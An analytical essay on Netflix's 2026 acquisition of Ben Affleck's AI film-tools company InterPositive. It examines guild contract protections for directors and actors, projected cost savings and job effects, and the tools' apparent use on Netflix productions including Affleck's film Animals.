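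Suppose, though, that the script called for a smile and the actor deliberately kept a straight face. The director liked it, but the studio later wants the smile. Because of the words "and/or", the studio could argue that following the script is enough, even if the result contradicts the performance. The actor could reply that generating a new expression goes beyond altering the scene he played. His argument seems stronger, since the exception is for alterations to existing work and no camera recorded that smile. But he might not learn of the change until he watches the film.

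The DGA's *Basic Agreement of 2023* gives the director a right to take part in discussions about inserts, which include close-ups of objects such as the keys. A director who is available also has the right to direct retakes and additional scenes. The 2026 changes extend the same approach to AI. The DGA's *Episodic Director Creative Rights* (2026), a summary for television directors, uses the phrase "footage is footage", meaning that the director directs it whether it comes from a camera or a computer. A studio that had an effects team generate the close-up without the director would probably be breaking the contract.

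### Relighting a scene against the director's wishes

Now suppose the director and cinematographer lit the kitchen so dimly that the brother's eyes are barely visible. The studio worries that people watching on phones won't see him, and asks InterPositive's team to brighten his face and the wall behind him.

The company's guardrails would probably allow a relighting request that the director opposes. Relighting is one of the tool's intended functions, the request starts from filmed footage, and it adds no actors. The software performs the same operation whether or not the director wants the change, and the result might even be technically excellent.

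The directors' contract protects directors most while they prepare the first cut, when nobody may interfere or have someone else edit behind the director's back. For a one-hour television episode, that period is normally four days. On expensive series for the largest streaming services, directors get another 48 hours to work with the editor on the producer's notes, according to the DGA's post-production summary. Final lighting and colour work usually comes later, when the director has less protection.

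After that, the director still has the right to know the date, time and place of every post-production operation, and to attend and comment. This suits a colour grading session, which happens in a room at an agreed time, but relighting may run overnight on a group of computers. For the right to be useful there, the studio would have to tell the director before submitting the job and show them the result before putting it in the film.

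DGA (2026) describes the new agreement as establishing "Director's control over AI-generated footage". Members later approved it by an overwhelming margin, according to the DGA. The guild's summary for television directors says only that the employer can't use generative AI on creative elements "without consulting you", which is weaker than the veto that "control" suggests.

The same summary uses stronger wording for stunts, which an employer can't add to the script or make harder unless the director consents. Under the main agreement, a studio also needs the director's permission to use video assist, the monitors that show the camera's picture on set, when making a cinema film. Because the negotiators wrote explicit vetoes for these cases, it is hard to read a duty to consult as a veto.

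It is also unclear whether a relit shot counts as AI-generated footage. There is a good case that it does, because the model may regenerate every frame. But even then, "footage is footage" gives the director the same rights as over a camera shot. A studio with final cut can already remove or darken a camera shot after hearing the director's objections, so it could also consult the director about the relighting and then go ahead.

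A director who wants more protection can negotiate for it personally. TheWrap's *DGA Unveils New Labor Contract Details* reports that studios must now disclose, while negotiating a director's employment, whether and how they will use AI on the project. The director could then ask for a contract clause requiring their approval of any relighting. The disclosure requirement may be the most useful new term for protecting a film's look, if the director has enough bargaining power to get that clause.

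### Filling a stadium with generated extras

A production needs 300 people in the stands for a football stadium scene and hires 40 extras. An effects artist can copy the extras into other seats, but each would appear an average of 7.5 times. The artist could also make digital replicas that move differently, or have a model generate 260 people who don't exist.

The limits on function may not prevent the last option. Netflix has said the tools don't create actors from a simple prompt, but adding a crowd could count as enhancing a background. The difference between creating actors and enhancing a background is small at the back of the stadium. With the earlier camera's 35 mm lens and 25 mm wide sensor, a face 16 cm wide is about 23 pixels across at 40 metres but over 180 at 5 metres, where an audience could recognise the person.

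If the production makes replicas of the 40 extras, the actors' contract applies even if nobody scanned them. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024) treats replicas of background actors as a separate category, and the 2026 terms extend the protections to replicas made from ordinary footage.

If the production generates invented people, the rules on "synthetics" may apply instead. A synthetic is an AI-generated figure that looks like a real performer but not like any identifiable person, in a role for which the producer hired nobody. Producers have agreed not to use one in a role a human would otherwise play unless it brings "significant additional value". They must also notify the union and bargain before using one. If they break the rules, the union can seek damages in arbitration, and these may exceed the wages a human would have earned.

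TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* reports that the contract doesn't define "significant additional value" but requires the producer to compare the synthetic with both a digital replica and a human performer. That makes the 260 strangers harder to justify, because replicas of the 40 extras could fill most of the same seats. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, expects the process to take about a month, which could discourage a production on a tight schedule.

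The studio might argue that a 23-pixel figure isn't playing a role. Effects companies have filled distant stands with computer-made people for decades, and the rule seems aimed mainly at characters an audience would notice. The union's argument would be much stronger for someone in the front row who stands up and shouts at the referee.

If the model learned from footage of the 40 extras, it could also give a supposed stranger one extra's eyes and another's mouth. SAG-AFTRA (2023) says performers have a right to consent when a producer uses their name and features to prompt a system and the result has a recognisable facial feature. That wording fits someone typing an actor's name into a generator, but it fits less well when nobody names the extra and the model reproduces her nose because it trained on the dailies.

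Even strong protection for extras wouldn't necessarily protect creative intent. Extras want to protect their likenesses and their work, while the director may want a full stadium and be delighted with a generated crowd. A guardrail designed to carry out the director's wishes wouldn't stop the tool from generating that crowd.

### Who can stop a change

Several people working on a film have their own intentions, although the term "creative intent" is singular. In the dim kitchen scene, the cinematographer may want deep shadows, while the editor wants a clear view of the brother's reaction. The director may agree with one of them at first and the other later, and the studio may want the whole scene brighter.

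| Person | What they can usually insist on | Can they block a change? |
|---|---|---|
| Director | An uninterrupted first cut, then consultation | Only during that cut, or with approval rights in their own contract |
| Cinematographer | Whatever their own contract provides | Usually not |
| Editor | Very little under the directors' contract | No |
| Actor | Consent to many uses of a digital replica | Sometimes, for their own likeness |
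| Studio with final cut | The final version of the film | Yes |

The editor's position is particularly weak. Until the director's cut is ready, the editor makes changes on the director's instructions. On a cinema film, the studio can then dismiss the editor after giving the director two business days' notice and a chance to object. Under the DGA agreement, the studio makes the final decision unless the director has negotiated a right to approve it.

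The director's deal memorandum names the person who has final cut. A famous director may be able to negotiate to be that person, but someone hired for the fifth episode of a series usually can't. The same InterPositive tool would therefore protect the first director's intent and could help a studio override the second's.

Bela Bajaria, Netflix's chief content officer, wrote in the company's announcement that its relationship with artists includes "ensuring they have the power to decide how their films and shows are made". The standard contract guarantees most directors only a right to take part in the discussion, and the person with final cut can still overrule them.

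## Does the technology only remove logistical and technical obstacles?

Affleck explained the tools' purpose most clearly in the five-minute video that Netflix released with the deal on 5 March 2026, in which he appears with two Netflix executives, Bela Bajaria and Elizabeth Stone. Moltenbrey reports him saying that colleagues are startled and unnerved when they first see the tools. He tells them they could shoot a film together on a stage and concentrate on its performance, tension, meaning and humanity. He wants to remove "all the logistical, difficult, technical stuff that often gets in the way".

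He was talking to a nervous industry. The Next Web suggests that Netflix made the video to get ahead of an obvious question, which was whether it was quietly automating people's jobs. A reassuring line in a company video is not a technical description, but this one does contain an argument:

1. Some of the work on a film is an obstacle and not a creative choice.
2. The tools take over only that work.
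3. So filmmakers gain freedom and lose nothing that matters.

Affleck hasn't set out this argument in steps, and he might word the last step more modestly. But he has made similar claims since. In October he described the aim as something "that did not displace people", according to The News International.

### Carrying a lamp and deciding where to put it

Some obstacles in filming add nothing to the film, such as a visible stunt wire or a long wait for the right light. If the crew filming the kitchen scene waits two hours for a cloud to pass, the director loses two hours with the actors. Moving the lamps for each of the five set-ups might take 40 minutes, or more than three hours in all. A director who could skip some of that work and waiting would have time for more takes.

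The second step is a problem because the same people often do the labour and make the choice within the same few minutes. Suppose the cinematographer and the gaffer, who runs the lighting crew, put a lamp outside the kitchen window. Carrying it there is labour. Then they look at the brother in his chair and lower the lamp by 30 centimetres, so that the light reaches his mouth but leaves his eyes dark. They may not have thought of that choice until they saw him sitting there.

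Even the most technical-looking parts of a shot involve this kind of choice. Follows explains that a low or high camera angle often changes how powerful or vulnerable a character appears, and that a camera movement can signal emphasis. InterPositive's captioner patent treats both angle and movement as labels. On Affleck's own film *Air*, the cinematographer Robert Richardson had a set of custom Panavision lenses, which Affleck called "excellent" in the interview *Ben Affleck on AIR* (Fauer, 2023). Cinematographers usually have lenses customised to get a particular look.

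Relighting a scene afterwards still involves choosing where the light comes from. The cinematographer could try ten lamp positions on screen, which might give them more control than they had on set. Or an effects artist, given only the note "brighter", could choose the direction without consulting anyone. If nobody specifies a direction, the model will still produce one, based on its training footage. Only the first case fits Affleck's account well.

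Set dressing is a harder case for him. Set dressers choose and arrange the furniture and objects on a set. Suppose the kitchen has 200 visible objects, including a pile of unopened letters from the bank and a child's mug in a house with no children. If the production films on a bare stage and the director describes only ten objects to a model, the model has to supply the other 190. Those will probably look like things people keep in kitchens, but nobody will have thought about why this family owns them.

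The actors lose something too. The sister can't pick up the child's mug during an argument if the mug isn't added until three months later. Affleck wants to remove obstacles to performance, but a bare stage could also remove things that actors use to perform.

A set decorator could instead dress the generated kitchen at a computer, object by object. That would preserve most of the decorator's judgement and at least some of their wages. So the second step can be true of the software, depending on whom the production hires to use it.

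Effects work is more mixed. Tracing the brother's outline 96 times for a four-second shot is almost pure drudgery, and many artists would happily give it up. Deciding how much haze to put outside the window is a creative choice, because it affects whether the room feels cut off from the street. Many effects artists also start their careers by tracing outlines and painting out wires. In Netflix's announcement, Affleck praises human judgement that "takes decades to build". If the tools take over the junior work, the industry will need another way to train people for senior work.

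At the CNBC conference in November 2024, Affleck said AI would take over the "more laborious, less creative, and more costly aspects of filmmaking", according to *Ben Affleck says AI can't 'replace human beings making films'* (Berger, 2024). These three descriptions don't always fit the same work. Designing a set can be costly and highly creative, while sorting the dailies is laborious and fairly cheap. A company that promises to save filmmakers money has the most reason to automate the costly work, whether or not it is creative.

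### The savings in the patent application

Affleck's company put numbers on those savings in a patent application that Affleck filed in 2024. Deadline reviewed the application and reported on it on 1 April 2026. Deadline's summary, which appears in Ground News' *Before Netflix Deal, Ben Affleck's AI Firm Set Aggressive Production Cost-Cutting Targets* (2026), says the company promised "significant cost savings for film and TV producers". Moneywise and Beverly Boy relay the detailed figures. The table's last column, which shows when a production normally spends the money, is not from the application.

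| Part of the budget | Projected saving | When the production normally spends it |
|---|---|---|
| Extras and stand-ins | 70% | During the shoot |
| Visual effects | 50% | Mostly after the shoot |
| Set dressing | 40% | Before and during the shoot |
| Additional units away from the main location | 40% | During the shoot |
| Art department | 30% | Mostly before the shoot |

Visual effects is the only one of the five that belongs mainly to post-production. A tool that repairs footage can't recover money already spent on set dressing, so to save 40 per cent there, a production has to decide before the shoot to dress less of the set and generate the rest with a model. Most of these projections therefore depend on planning to replace work rather than on fixing shots that went wrong.

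Some of the uses in the application sound like repairs. Beverly Boy's list of targets includes reshoots and insert shots, such as the close-up of the house keys. It also includes extras, second units (smaller crews that film without the main cast) and aerial photography. The application describes letting a production "shoot close to home" when the film is set somewhere distant. That would remove a logistical burden, but also the work of a crew in the distant city.

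The art department figure is the hardest to reconcile with Affleck's remark. In a typical American budget, that line covers the production designer, the art directors and the people who draw the sets, while construction often has a separate line. If the application follows the usual layout, a 30 per cent saving means paying for less design work, which few directors would consider a logistical or technical obstacle.

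The application also gives an overall saving, "conservatively reaching at least 10% to 20%", but accounts differ on which costs the percentage applies to. Moneywise, citing Deadline reporter Dade Hayes, says it applies to below-the-line costs, which exclude the writers, directors, producers and lead actors. Beverly Boy says it applies to total production costs. The gap between these two totals is large on a film with expensive stars.

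An example in the application takes $7 million off a $32.1 million below-the-line budget:

7 ÷ 32.1 = 0.218, or 21.8 per cent

That is slightly above the top of the conservative range if the range refers to below-the-line costs. It would also fit Beverly Boy's reading if the film's total budget were between $35 million and $70 million, since $7 million is 20 per cent of the first and 10 per cent of the second. The example therefore doesn't show which reading is correct.

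Another passage may explain the confusion. According to Beverly Boy, the application takes the $140.5 billion that major companies spent on content in 2022 and estimates that cutting spending on original productions by 20 per cent would save between $8.43 billion and $16.86 billion. Those savings assume that original productions made up between 30 and 60 per cent of that total. Here the 20 per cent seems to apply to everything a production spends, including the stars' pay, so the application may use the same percentage in two ways. For the conservative range, below-the-line costs are the better reading, because Moneywise attributes that reading to the reporter who read the application.

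Moneywise makes a similar jump when it takes 20 per cent off all of Netflix's annual content spending, roughly $18 billion, and gets a saving of more than $3.5 billion a year. The $18 billion includes pay for stars and writers. If half of it went on below-the-line costs, saving 10 to 20 per cent of those costs would come to $0.9 billion to $1.8 billion a year. Even the lower figure would cover the $587 million purchase price within a year.

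All of these savings are projections. The company planned to charge customers a share of what they saved, so it had a reason to make the savings look large. The $7 million may not account for that fee. If the fee were a quarter of the savings, the producer would keep $5.25 million, or about 16 per cent of the budget. But video models have improved a great deal since 2024, so a projection that was optimistic then may be less so now.

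The A.V. Club's *We all know what AI mogul Ben Affleck means when he talks* singles out the application's plan to recruit "ambassadors" among directors, though the practice is common. Lending equipment to a famous director is good advertising. Affleck told Fauer that *Air* got three prototype cameras directly from the manufacturer, ARRI, and that he thought it was the first film to use the model.

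Directors also make sense to recruit because they can ask for a tool and keep their own jobs when a production uses it. Set dressers, whose budget would shrink by 40 per cent, might be harder to persuade. Since the sale, Affleck has done much of an ambassador's work himself. Michigan Public reports that Kimberly Owczarski, who studies media franchises at Texas Christian University, told NPR that his status gives "substantial weight" to his promotion of responsible AI.

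### What The A.V. Club and Jason Fisher object to

The A.V. Club's main complaint is about whose judgement counts. It argues that since the sale Affleck has favoured the word "creators", which seems to cover only jobs he has held himself, such as writing, directing and acting. It says his praise of human judgement makes no sense when thousands of individual judgements would disappear along with skilled below-the-line jobs.

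The complaint about the word "creators" is a little unfair, because Affleck also says he built the tools around the language of cinematographers, who are usually paid from the below-the-line budget. But the savings table supports the larger point. A set decorator's eye also takes years to develop, and the application counts part of what a production pays for it as a saving.

The A.V. Club also notes that Affleck talked much more openly about costs before the sale. At the CNBC conference, he said "I wouldn't like to be in the visual effects business" and described the people in it as "in trouble". He predicted that work that used to be expensive would cost much less, and that this would "hammer that space". He added that "maybe it shouldn't take 1,000 people to render something".

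His own company hoped to profit from the fall in prices he was forecasting, though that doesn't make the forecast wrong. According to the dates on Prosecution Insights, the company had filed its provisional synthetic-data application five months before the conference, and it filed the full version within two weeks of his remarks.

Jason Fisher, a former head of production at Disney+, Paramount and AMC Networks who now runs the consultancy Stage Runner, expects AI to change how films are shot. In a TikTok video on 10 April 2026, he argued that what Affleck had left out mattered more than what he had said, Moneywise reports. Fisher predicts a "gray stage" workflow, in which actors perform on a stripped-down soundstage and AI adds the backgrounds, extras and lighting afterwards.

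Jason Fisher first went to Los Angeles hoping to become a production designer and later oversaw production on series including *The Mandalorian*, according to the notes for *Movie Exec Jason Fisher on the Next Phase*, an episode of Here's The Thing with Alec Baldwin. That series often replaced locations with a stage surrounded by large video screens. Artists built much of the scenery before the shoot, so the cinematographer could see it and light the actors to match. On a gray stage, filmmakers would make those decisions about scenery and lighting after the shoot.

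Netflix hasn't announced that it will make films this way, and Fisher is partly guessing from a patent application. But his guess fits what Affleck told his colleagues, that they could shoot "on a stage" and leave the logistics out. It fits the application's figures even better, since a production saves most on sets and extras by doing without them during the shoot.

Even writers who like the tools expect some job losses. No Film School (2026) calls Affleck's view perhaps the most level-headed in the debate, but also expects crews to get much smaller and some people to lose their jobs. Newsshooter says the technology "theoretically replaces a ton of jobs". According to Duke University, production workers worry that studios have an incentive to replace them with AI, and that the quality of the work will suffer. Their union, IATSE, told NPR only that it doesn't comment on mergers and acquisitions.

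### Would cheaper films mean more of them?

Netflix's executives reply that the tools support artists. In the company's announcement, Stone says innovation should "empower storytellers, not replace them". Bajaria goes further and says new tools shouldn't "replace the work of writers, directors, actors, and crews". Her mention of crews matters because they do most of the work in the savings table. Both executives describe what Netflix believes, but neither promises to keep any particular job.

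In the video, Bajaria also said the technology was about making things better, not cheaper. Moneywise quotes her as saying "not really about cheaper", while Moltenbrey's version is "not always about cheaper", which leaves more room for cost cuts. In 2024, Netflix's co-chief executive Ted Sarandos said there was a bigger business in making content 10 per cent better than in making it 50 per cent cheaper, according to The Next Web.

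A studio executive quoted in McKinsey's *How AI could reinvent film and TV production* says that when effects get cheaper, studios have historically spent the savings on making films look better instead of lowering their budgets. If that happens again, effects artists could keep much of their work, and studios would see little of the 50 per cent saving on effects.

Affleck replies that cheaper production could lead to more production. He told the CNBC conference that viewers might get two seasons of *House of the Dragon* in a year instead of one, and that studios facing the same demand "should just make more shows". According to Moneywise, he promised "more episodes of your favorite shows" and "more human work" in the 2026 video.

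The application's figures allow a rough test of this. Suppose a studio makes 100 films, each with the example's below-the-line budget of $32.1 million. If that budget fell to $25.1 million per film, the same money would pay for about 128 films. The studio would spend half as much on effects per film, so its total effects spending on 128 films would equal what it used to spend on 64. The table shows the same calculation for every budget line.

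| Part of the budget | Saving per film | Total spending after making 28% more films |
|---|---|---|
| Extras and stand-ins | 70% | 62% lower |
| Visual effects | 50% | 36% lower |
| Set dressing | 40% | 23% lower |
| Additional units | 40% | 23% lower |
| Art department | 30% | 10% lower |
| Any line with no saving | 0% | 28% higher |

So even if the studio spent every saved dollar on more films, the five groups together would end up with less money. Others, such as caterers and sound recordists, would gain if the studio still spent the same amount on them per film. The calculation leaves out pay for the extra films' writers, directors and stars, so the real number of extra films would be lower.

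Doubling production, as in the *House of the Dragon* example, would return effects spending to its original level, but extras would still get 40 per cent less. Two films at $25.1 million each cost 56 per cent more than one at $32.1 million, so the studio would need another $18.1 million on top of the savings to make the second. According to TheWrap, Netflix planned to raise its content spending by 10 per cent in 2026.

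The same spending could support fewer jobs if an effects company put more of its budget into computing and less into artists, or paid fewer artists better. The studio executives McKinsey spoke to expect efficiency gains of up to 80 or 90 per cent in effects and 3D modelling. If that means 80 or 90 per cent less labour per shot, artists would need five to ten times as many shots to keep the same hours.

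The extra demand might come from outside the existing studios. McKinsey's *What AI could mean for film and TV production* suggests that the supply of content and the demand for it could both see a net increase if AI has similar effects to earlier production technologies. Affleck argued in 2024 that AI would lower the barrier to entry and let more people make films like *Good Will Hunting*. That's plausible for AI tools in general, but Netflix is keeping InterPositive's tools for its own creative partners.

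He also imagined viewers paying for custom episodes of *Succession*, which he admitted might be "a little janky". Such episodes could bring in revenue for the industry without creating any work for set dressers.

### Jobs lost, and how many of them to AI

By October 2026, Affleck was saying that films using AI have the same number of people working on them and that "in fact, more people technically are being employed" (Fore, 2026, *Ben Affleck says predictions that AI will wipe out jobs*). He also said he hadn't seen anyone in Hollywood use AI just to "smash costs". He didn't name the films or give figures.

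He could be right about the number of people employed even if the amount of paid work falls. The application projects a 20 per cent shorter shoot, according to Beverly Boy. For example, a crew of 100 working for 50 days does 5,000 days of paid work. If the production adds ten AI specialists and finishes in 40 days, 110 people do 4,400 days of paid work. A count of one film's crew can also miss an outside effects company that no longer gets the contract.

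Affleck has shown some concern for crews' pay. He and Matt Damon persuaded Netflix to agree to bonuses for the crew of *The Rip* if the film did well, according to The Daily Star's *Matt Damon on why streaming is pushing filmmakers to rethink storytelling*. However, a bonus only helps people who are on the crew.

The official figures look worse than his account. Fore cites Labor Department data showing that American film and video production lost 49,000 jobs between 2016 and 2026, a fall of 21 per cent. That means employment fell from roughly 233,000 to 184,000.

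AI is very unlikely to have caused most of that decline, since generated video was of little use to professional productions before about 2024. Fortune (2024) blames streaming companies' competition for viewers, which drove up production and marketing costs until studios merged and laid people off. The Ankler links lost jobs to studios ordering fewer series and cancelling some they had already ordered. The 2023 strikes and the pandemic also stopped a lot of work.

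The figures are also a poor guide to effects jobs. American industry statistics normally count specialist effects and post-production companies separately from film production, so the 49,000 probably leaves out many of the artists Affleck was talking about in 2024. Moneywise says that more than two million people do tracing, compositing and other effects work outside the actors' union protections. That can't be right for the United States, because it would be about ten times the number of people employed in all film and video production.

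A survey of 300 entertainment industry leaders, which Berger reported in 2024, provides somewhat more direct evidence. Three-quarters of them said AI tools had supported the elimination, reduction or consolidation of jobs at their companies. The Concept Art Association and the Animation Guild commissioned the survey, and both represent artists who have a lot to lose from AI. The result is also a share of leaders, not jobs, so a leader whose company merged two posts counts the same as one whose company closed a department.

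## Use on Netflix productions and in Affleck's film Animals

Netflix was putting generated footage in its shows before it bought InterPositive. In July 2025 it announced that the Argentine science-fiction series *El Eternauta* contained the "very first GenAI final footage to appear on screen" in one of its shows or films, according to Gizmodo's *Netflix Taps Ben Affleck to Help Get More Filmmakers to Use AI*. "Final" footage is what viewers see, not a rough version that artists replace later. The footage showed a building collapsing in Buenos Aires. Ted Sarandos said the team finished it ten times faster than it could have with ordinary effects tools, and that the show couldn't otherwise have afforded it.

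That October, Netflix told shareholders about two more uses. AI made actors look younger in *Happy Gilmore 2*, and the producers of *Billionaires' Bunker* used it for concept art, the drawings that help a team plan how a show will look. Netflix presented both as generative AI, though only the first appears on screen.

### 300 titles and 17 minutes of a documentary

A year later, the numbers were much larger. In its *Q2 26 Shareholder Letter* (2026), dated 16 July, Netflix reports that roughly 300 titles had used generative AI so far that year, with post-production accounting for the largest share of the work. The count seems to include every stage from concept art to delivery, so it is a poor guide to how much generated footage viewers see.

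InterPositive can account for only a small part of the 300 titles in 28 weeks, which is nearly 11 a week. The company had 16 people, and in March its tool wasn't ready for every production. It had no track record with other studios. *顶流明星的公司，卖了40亿* (2026), an article in the Chinese news magazine 中国新闻周刊, notes that InterPositive had released almost no public products when Netflix bought it.

The letter names three titles: *Glory* from India, *Brasil 70: A Saga do Tri* from Brazil, and the American documentary *The American Experiment*. The tasks were enhancing crowds, creating historical battles and making establishing shots, the wide views that show where a scene takes place. Netflix doesn't say which tasks were done for which title, and it doesn't credit InterPositive with any of them. *The American Experiment* came out in June, three months after the sale, so work on its effects had probably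 begun with other tools.

The documentary also has the most detailed figures of any title. *Netflix used AI to produce 17 minutes of a documentary* (Gerut, 2026) reports that its five episodes contain 17 minutes of AI-enhanced footage, which Sarandos said the production made "twice as fast and at half the cost". At four seconds a shot, that would be about 255 shots, far more than a single scene of a collapsing building.

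Whether halving the cost of effects saves money depends on what the production would have done without AI. If a battle costs $1 million with AI instead of $2 million with traditional effects, a production that had budgeted $2 million for it saves $1 million, but one that would have cut the battle spends an extra $1 million to include it. Netflix told shareholders that some productions would have had to leave out key shots without generative AI, so some of its savings may be on shots it would not otherwise have made. Those shots probably didn't take work from effects artists. The 50 per cent figure matches the saving on visual effects projected in Affleck's patent application, but it is weak support for that projection because the footage may have nothing to do with his company.

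On Netflix's second-quarter 2026 earnings call, Morgan Stanley analyst Sean Diffley asked what Netflix had learned from the InterPositive deal, and whether any savings would reduce its $20 billion content budget or go into more content and better pay. Sarandos called the results "early days", Gerut reports. He expected savings from generative AI in general to go mostly into more content.

Another A.V. Club article claims that Netflix had already begun using "the technology" to generate scenes. This more likely refers to generative AI in general, which Netflix certainly used for that purpose in *El Eternauta*, than to InterPositive's tools. The July letter doesn't support the claim if it refers to InterPositive's tools, and "early days" would be an odd description of tools already generating whole scenes.

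### Affleck tests his own tools

*Animals*, which Netflix released on 9 October 2026, is a much stronger candidate. Affleck co-wrote and directed the film, and he plays a Los Angeles mayoral candidate whose son is kidnapped. On 30 September he told the Bloomberg Screentime conference that he had used AI "for lots of things" in the film. According to AV Club, he was "a little bit hesitant" to say what those uses were, because filmmakers are trying to create an illusion. He compared disclosing them to a magician opening a show by revealing where the second bunny is hidden and which spectator is a plant.

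Within days, Affleck seems to have become a little more open about his use of AI. TheWrap promoted its interview with him, Chitwood's *Ben Affleck on the Original Version of Animals, Using AI* (2026), as covering what he used AI for in the film.

The Screentime quotations don't establish that Affleck used InterPositive's tools, though AV Club assumes that he did. However, *Ben Affleck reveals he used AI in new movie Animals* and other reports print the key sentence as "I used (AI) for lots of things". Reporters put brackets around words they have supplied, so Affleck may have said "it", which may have meant his own company's tools.

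Affleck's rule against using AI trained on other people's work, which he repeated to The Hollywood Reporter that week, is better evidence. He had also spent four years building an alternative, and it would be strange not to use it on his own film. He very likely used InterPositive's tools for some of the work, but "lots of things" could also include the AI features now found in ordinary editing and grading programs.

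As a test of whether the tools respect a director's wishes, *Animals* is about as easy as a test can get.

| | An ordinary Netflix film | *Animals* |
|---|---|---|
| Who designed the tools | People the director may never have met | The director's own company |
| Who plays the lead, and may have to consent to changes | Another person | The director |
| Who advises Netflix on the technology | Another person | The director |
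| Notes from the studio | Often many | None, according to Affleck |

The last row comes from Cheng's report on the conference. If Netflix really gave no notes, the guardrails were never tested by a disagreement between the studio and the director. Affleck was also unlikely to find that the tools lacked a control he wanted, because his company had designed them around his preferences. A better test would be a first-time director who has no financial stake in the software and is working with a nervous studio.

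*Animals* could still show how the tools affect people other than Affleck, InterPositive's founder, such as cast members Kerry Washington, Gillian Anderson and Steven Yeun. If the production relit one of Washington's close-ups, it would be useful to hear from her whether anyone asked first, and from the cinematographer whether the new light was an improvement.

### The magician's argument

Affleck is right that knowing about an effect can spoil it. A viewer who has read that a model made the close-up of a ransom note will inspect the note for flaws and stop worrying about the kidnapped child. Another viewer, who knows only that the film used AI somewhere, may blame AI for a flaw it didn't cause, such as a bad wig.

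Another reason to keep quiet is that many filmmakers intensely dislike the technology. Gerut reports that Guillermo del Toro said he would "rather die" than use generative AI while he was promoting a film he had made for Netflix. TheWrap observes that Netflix has been cautious about the subject since its comments about *El Eternauta* drew some disapproval, and that it declined to make Affleck or InterPositive available for an interview about the sale.

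But the magician's argument only justifies staying silent before a film comes out. Effects companies routinely publish "breakdowns", clips that show a shot before and after their work, some time after a film's release. Audiences enjoy them, and they don't seem to spoil the films. On Joe Rogan's podcast in January 2026, Affleck said AI would be "a tool just like visual effects", according to Gizmodo. If so, he could follow the same custom. Netflix did something similar when it told shareholders about the de-aging in *Happy Gilmore 2*.

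Affleck also argued for openness at the same conference, saying people would stop finding AI terrifying once they had spent time with the tools and could "actually see what it is". That is a good reason to show them some shots from *Animals*.

According to *Ben Affleck explains his 'simple' approach to AI*, Affleck told The Hollywood Reporter that a filmmaker has "ruined" the shot if viewers notice the tool's work or can identify it. That is a sensible standard for judging effects, but it is useless for judging guardrails. If a tool brightens an actor's eyes and slightly softens her expression, and no viewer notices, the shot is a success by Affleck's standard, even if she hated the change or never heard about it. As the tools improve, people will be able to learn less about the guardrails by watching the film.

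Audiences probably need the least information. Most would want to know whether a performance is the actor's own, and the credits could include that. The European Union's AI Act takes roughly this approach to deepfakes, meaning AI-made or AI-altered footage that could pass for real. In an obviously fictional work, the makers must disclose only that such footage exists, in a way that doesn't spoil the viewer's enjoyment. Whether a relit close-up would count as a deepfake is debatable.

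A reviewer who admires the light in a scene normally credits the cinematographer. If an effects artist chose that light three months after filming, the reviewer is praising the wrong person, or blaming the wrong person if it looks terrible. To judge whether the tools kept to what the filmmakers intended, a critic would want to see some shots before and after the tools were used, including a few that the director rejected.

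Crew members most need to know who made each decision. The directors' new contract requires studios to disclose planned uses of AI while negotiating with a director, but that disclosure doesn't help a set decorator find out why half the set is missing, or help a cinematographer find out who asked for a shot to be brighter.

A production could publish a short record of its AI changes without revealing which shots they were in. For example, it might report that the film has 31 relit shots, four generated close-ups of objects and no generated faces, and that the cinematographer approved all but two of the changes. Outsiders would learn more about the guardrails from those two changes than from anything Affleck said on stage.

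Without something like this, it is hard to assess his claim that *Animals* is a good example of using AI ethically because it is "a very human movie". A film can be moving and humane even if its producers treated the crew badly, as many films made without AI have shown.

### Who can use the tools

For now, access depends on working with Netflix, which planned in March to reserve the tools for its creative partners. Affleck described the arrangement to The Hollywood Reporter as an invitation, along the lines of "Do you want to try this?"

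Directors can apparently say no, but this simple guardrail may be weaker than it sounds. A director waiting for Netflix to approve their next project has a reason to seem cooperative, and Affleck didn't say whether the invitation also goes to the cinematographer or the editor, whose work the tools would change.

In the same interview, he said he wanted to bring the technology to "companies who are guild signatories", meaning those that have signed the Hollywood union contracts. He contrasted them with tech platforms that might put someone in a film without permission or payment. The plural "companies" could mean he hopes other studios will get the tools too. But Netflix is itself a guild signatory, so he may also have been explaining why he sold to Netflix and not to a technology company with no union ties. He named no other studio, so the March plan remains the better guide to who has access.

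This arrangement is awkward for directors, who often move between studios. A director who learns to plan a shoot around these tools at Netflix would presumably have to do without them on a Disney film. Affleck is less likely to have this problem. TheWrap reports that about a week before the sale, Netflix signed a first-look deal with Artists Equity, the studio he runs with Matt Damon, which gives Netflix the first chance to take on its projects. If Netflix turned one down and a rival made it, Affleck might need permission to use the tools, even though he founded InterPositive.

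Netflix can change the terms at any time. Bela Bajaria, its chief content officer, said in March that the tools were about giving filmmakers "more choices, more control and more protection for their vision", according to Netflix. In October the company announced that Peter Rice would replace her on October 26, as Ortutay and Chapman (2026) report in *Netflix posts higher Q3 profit but revenue growth worries pull shares lower*. Rice may well agree with her statement, but it was not a contract and doesn't bind him.
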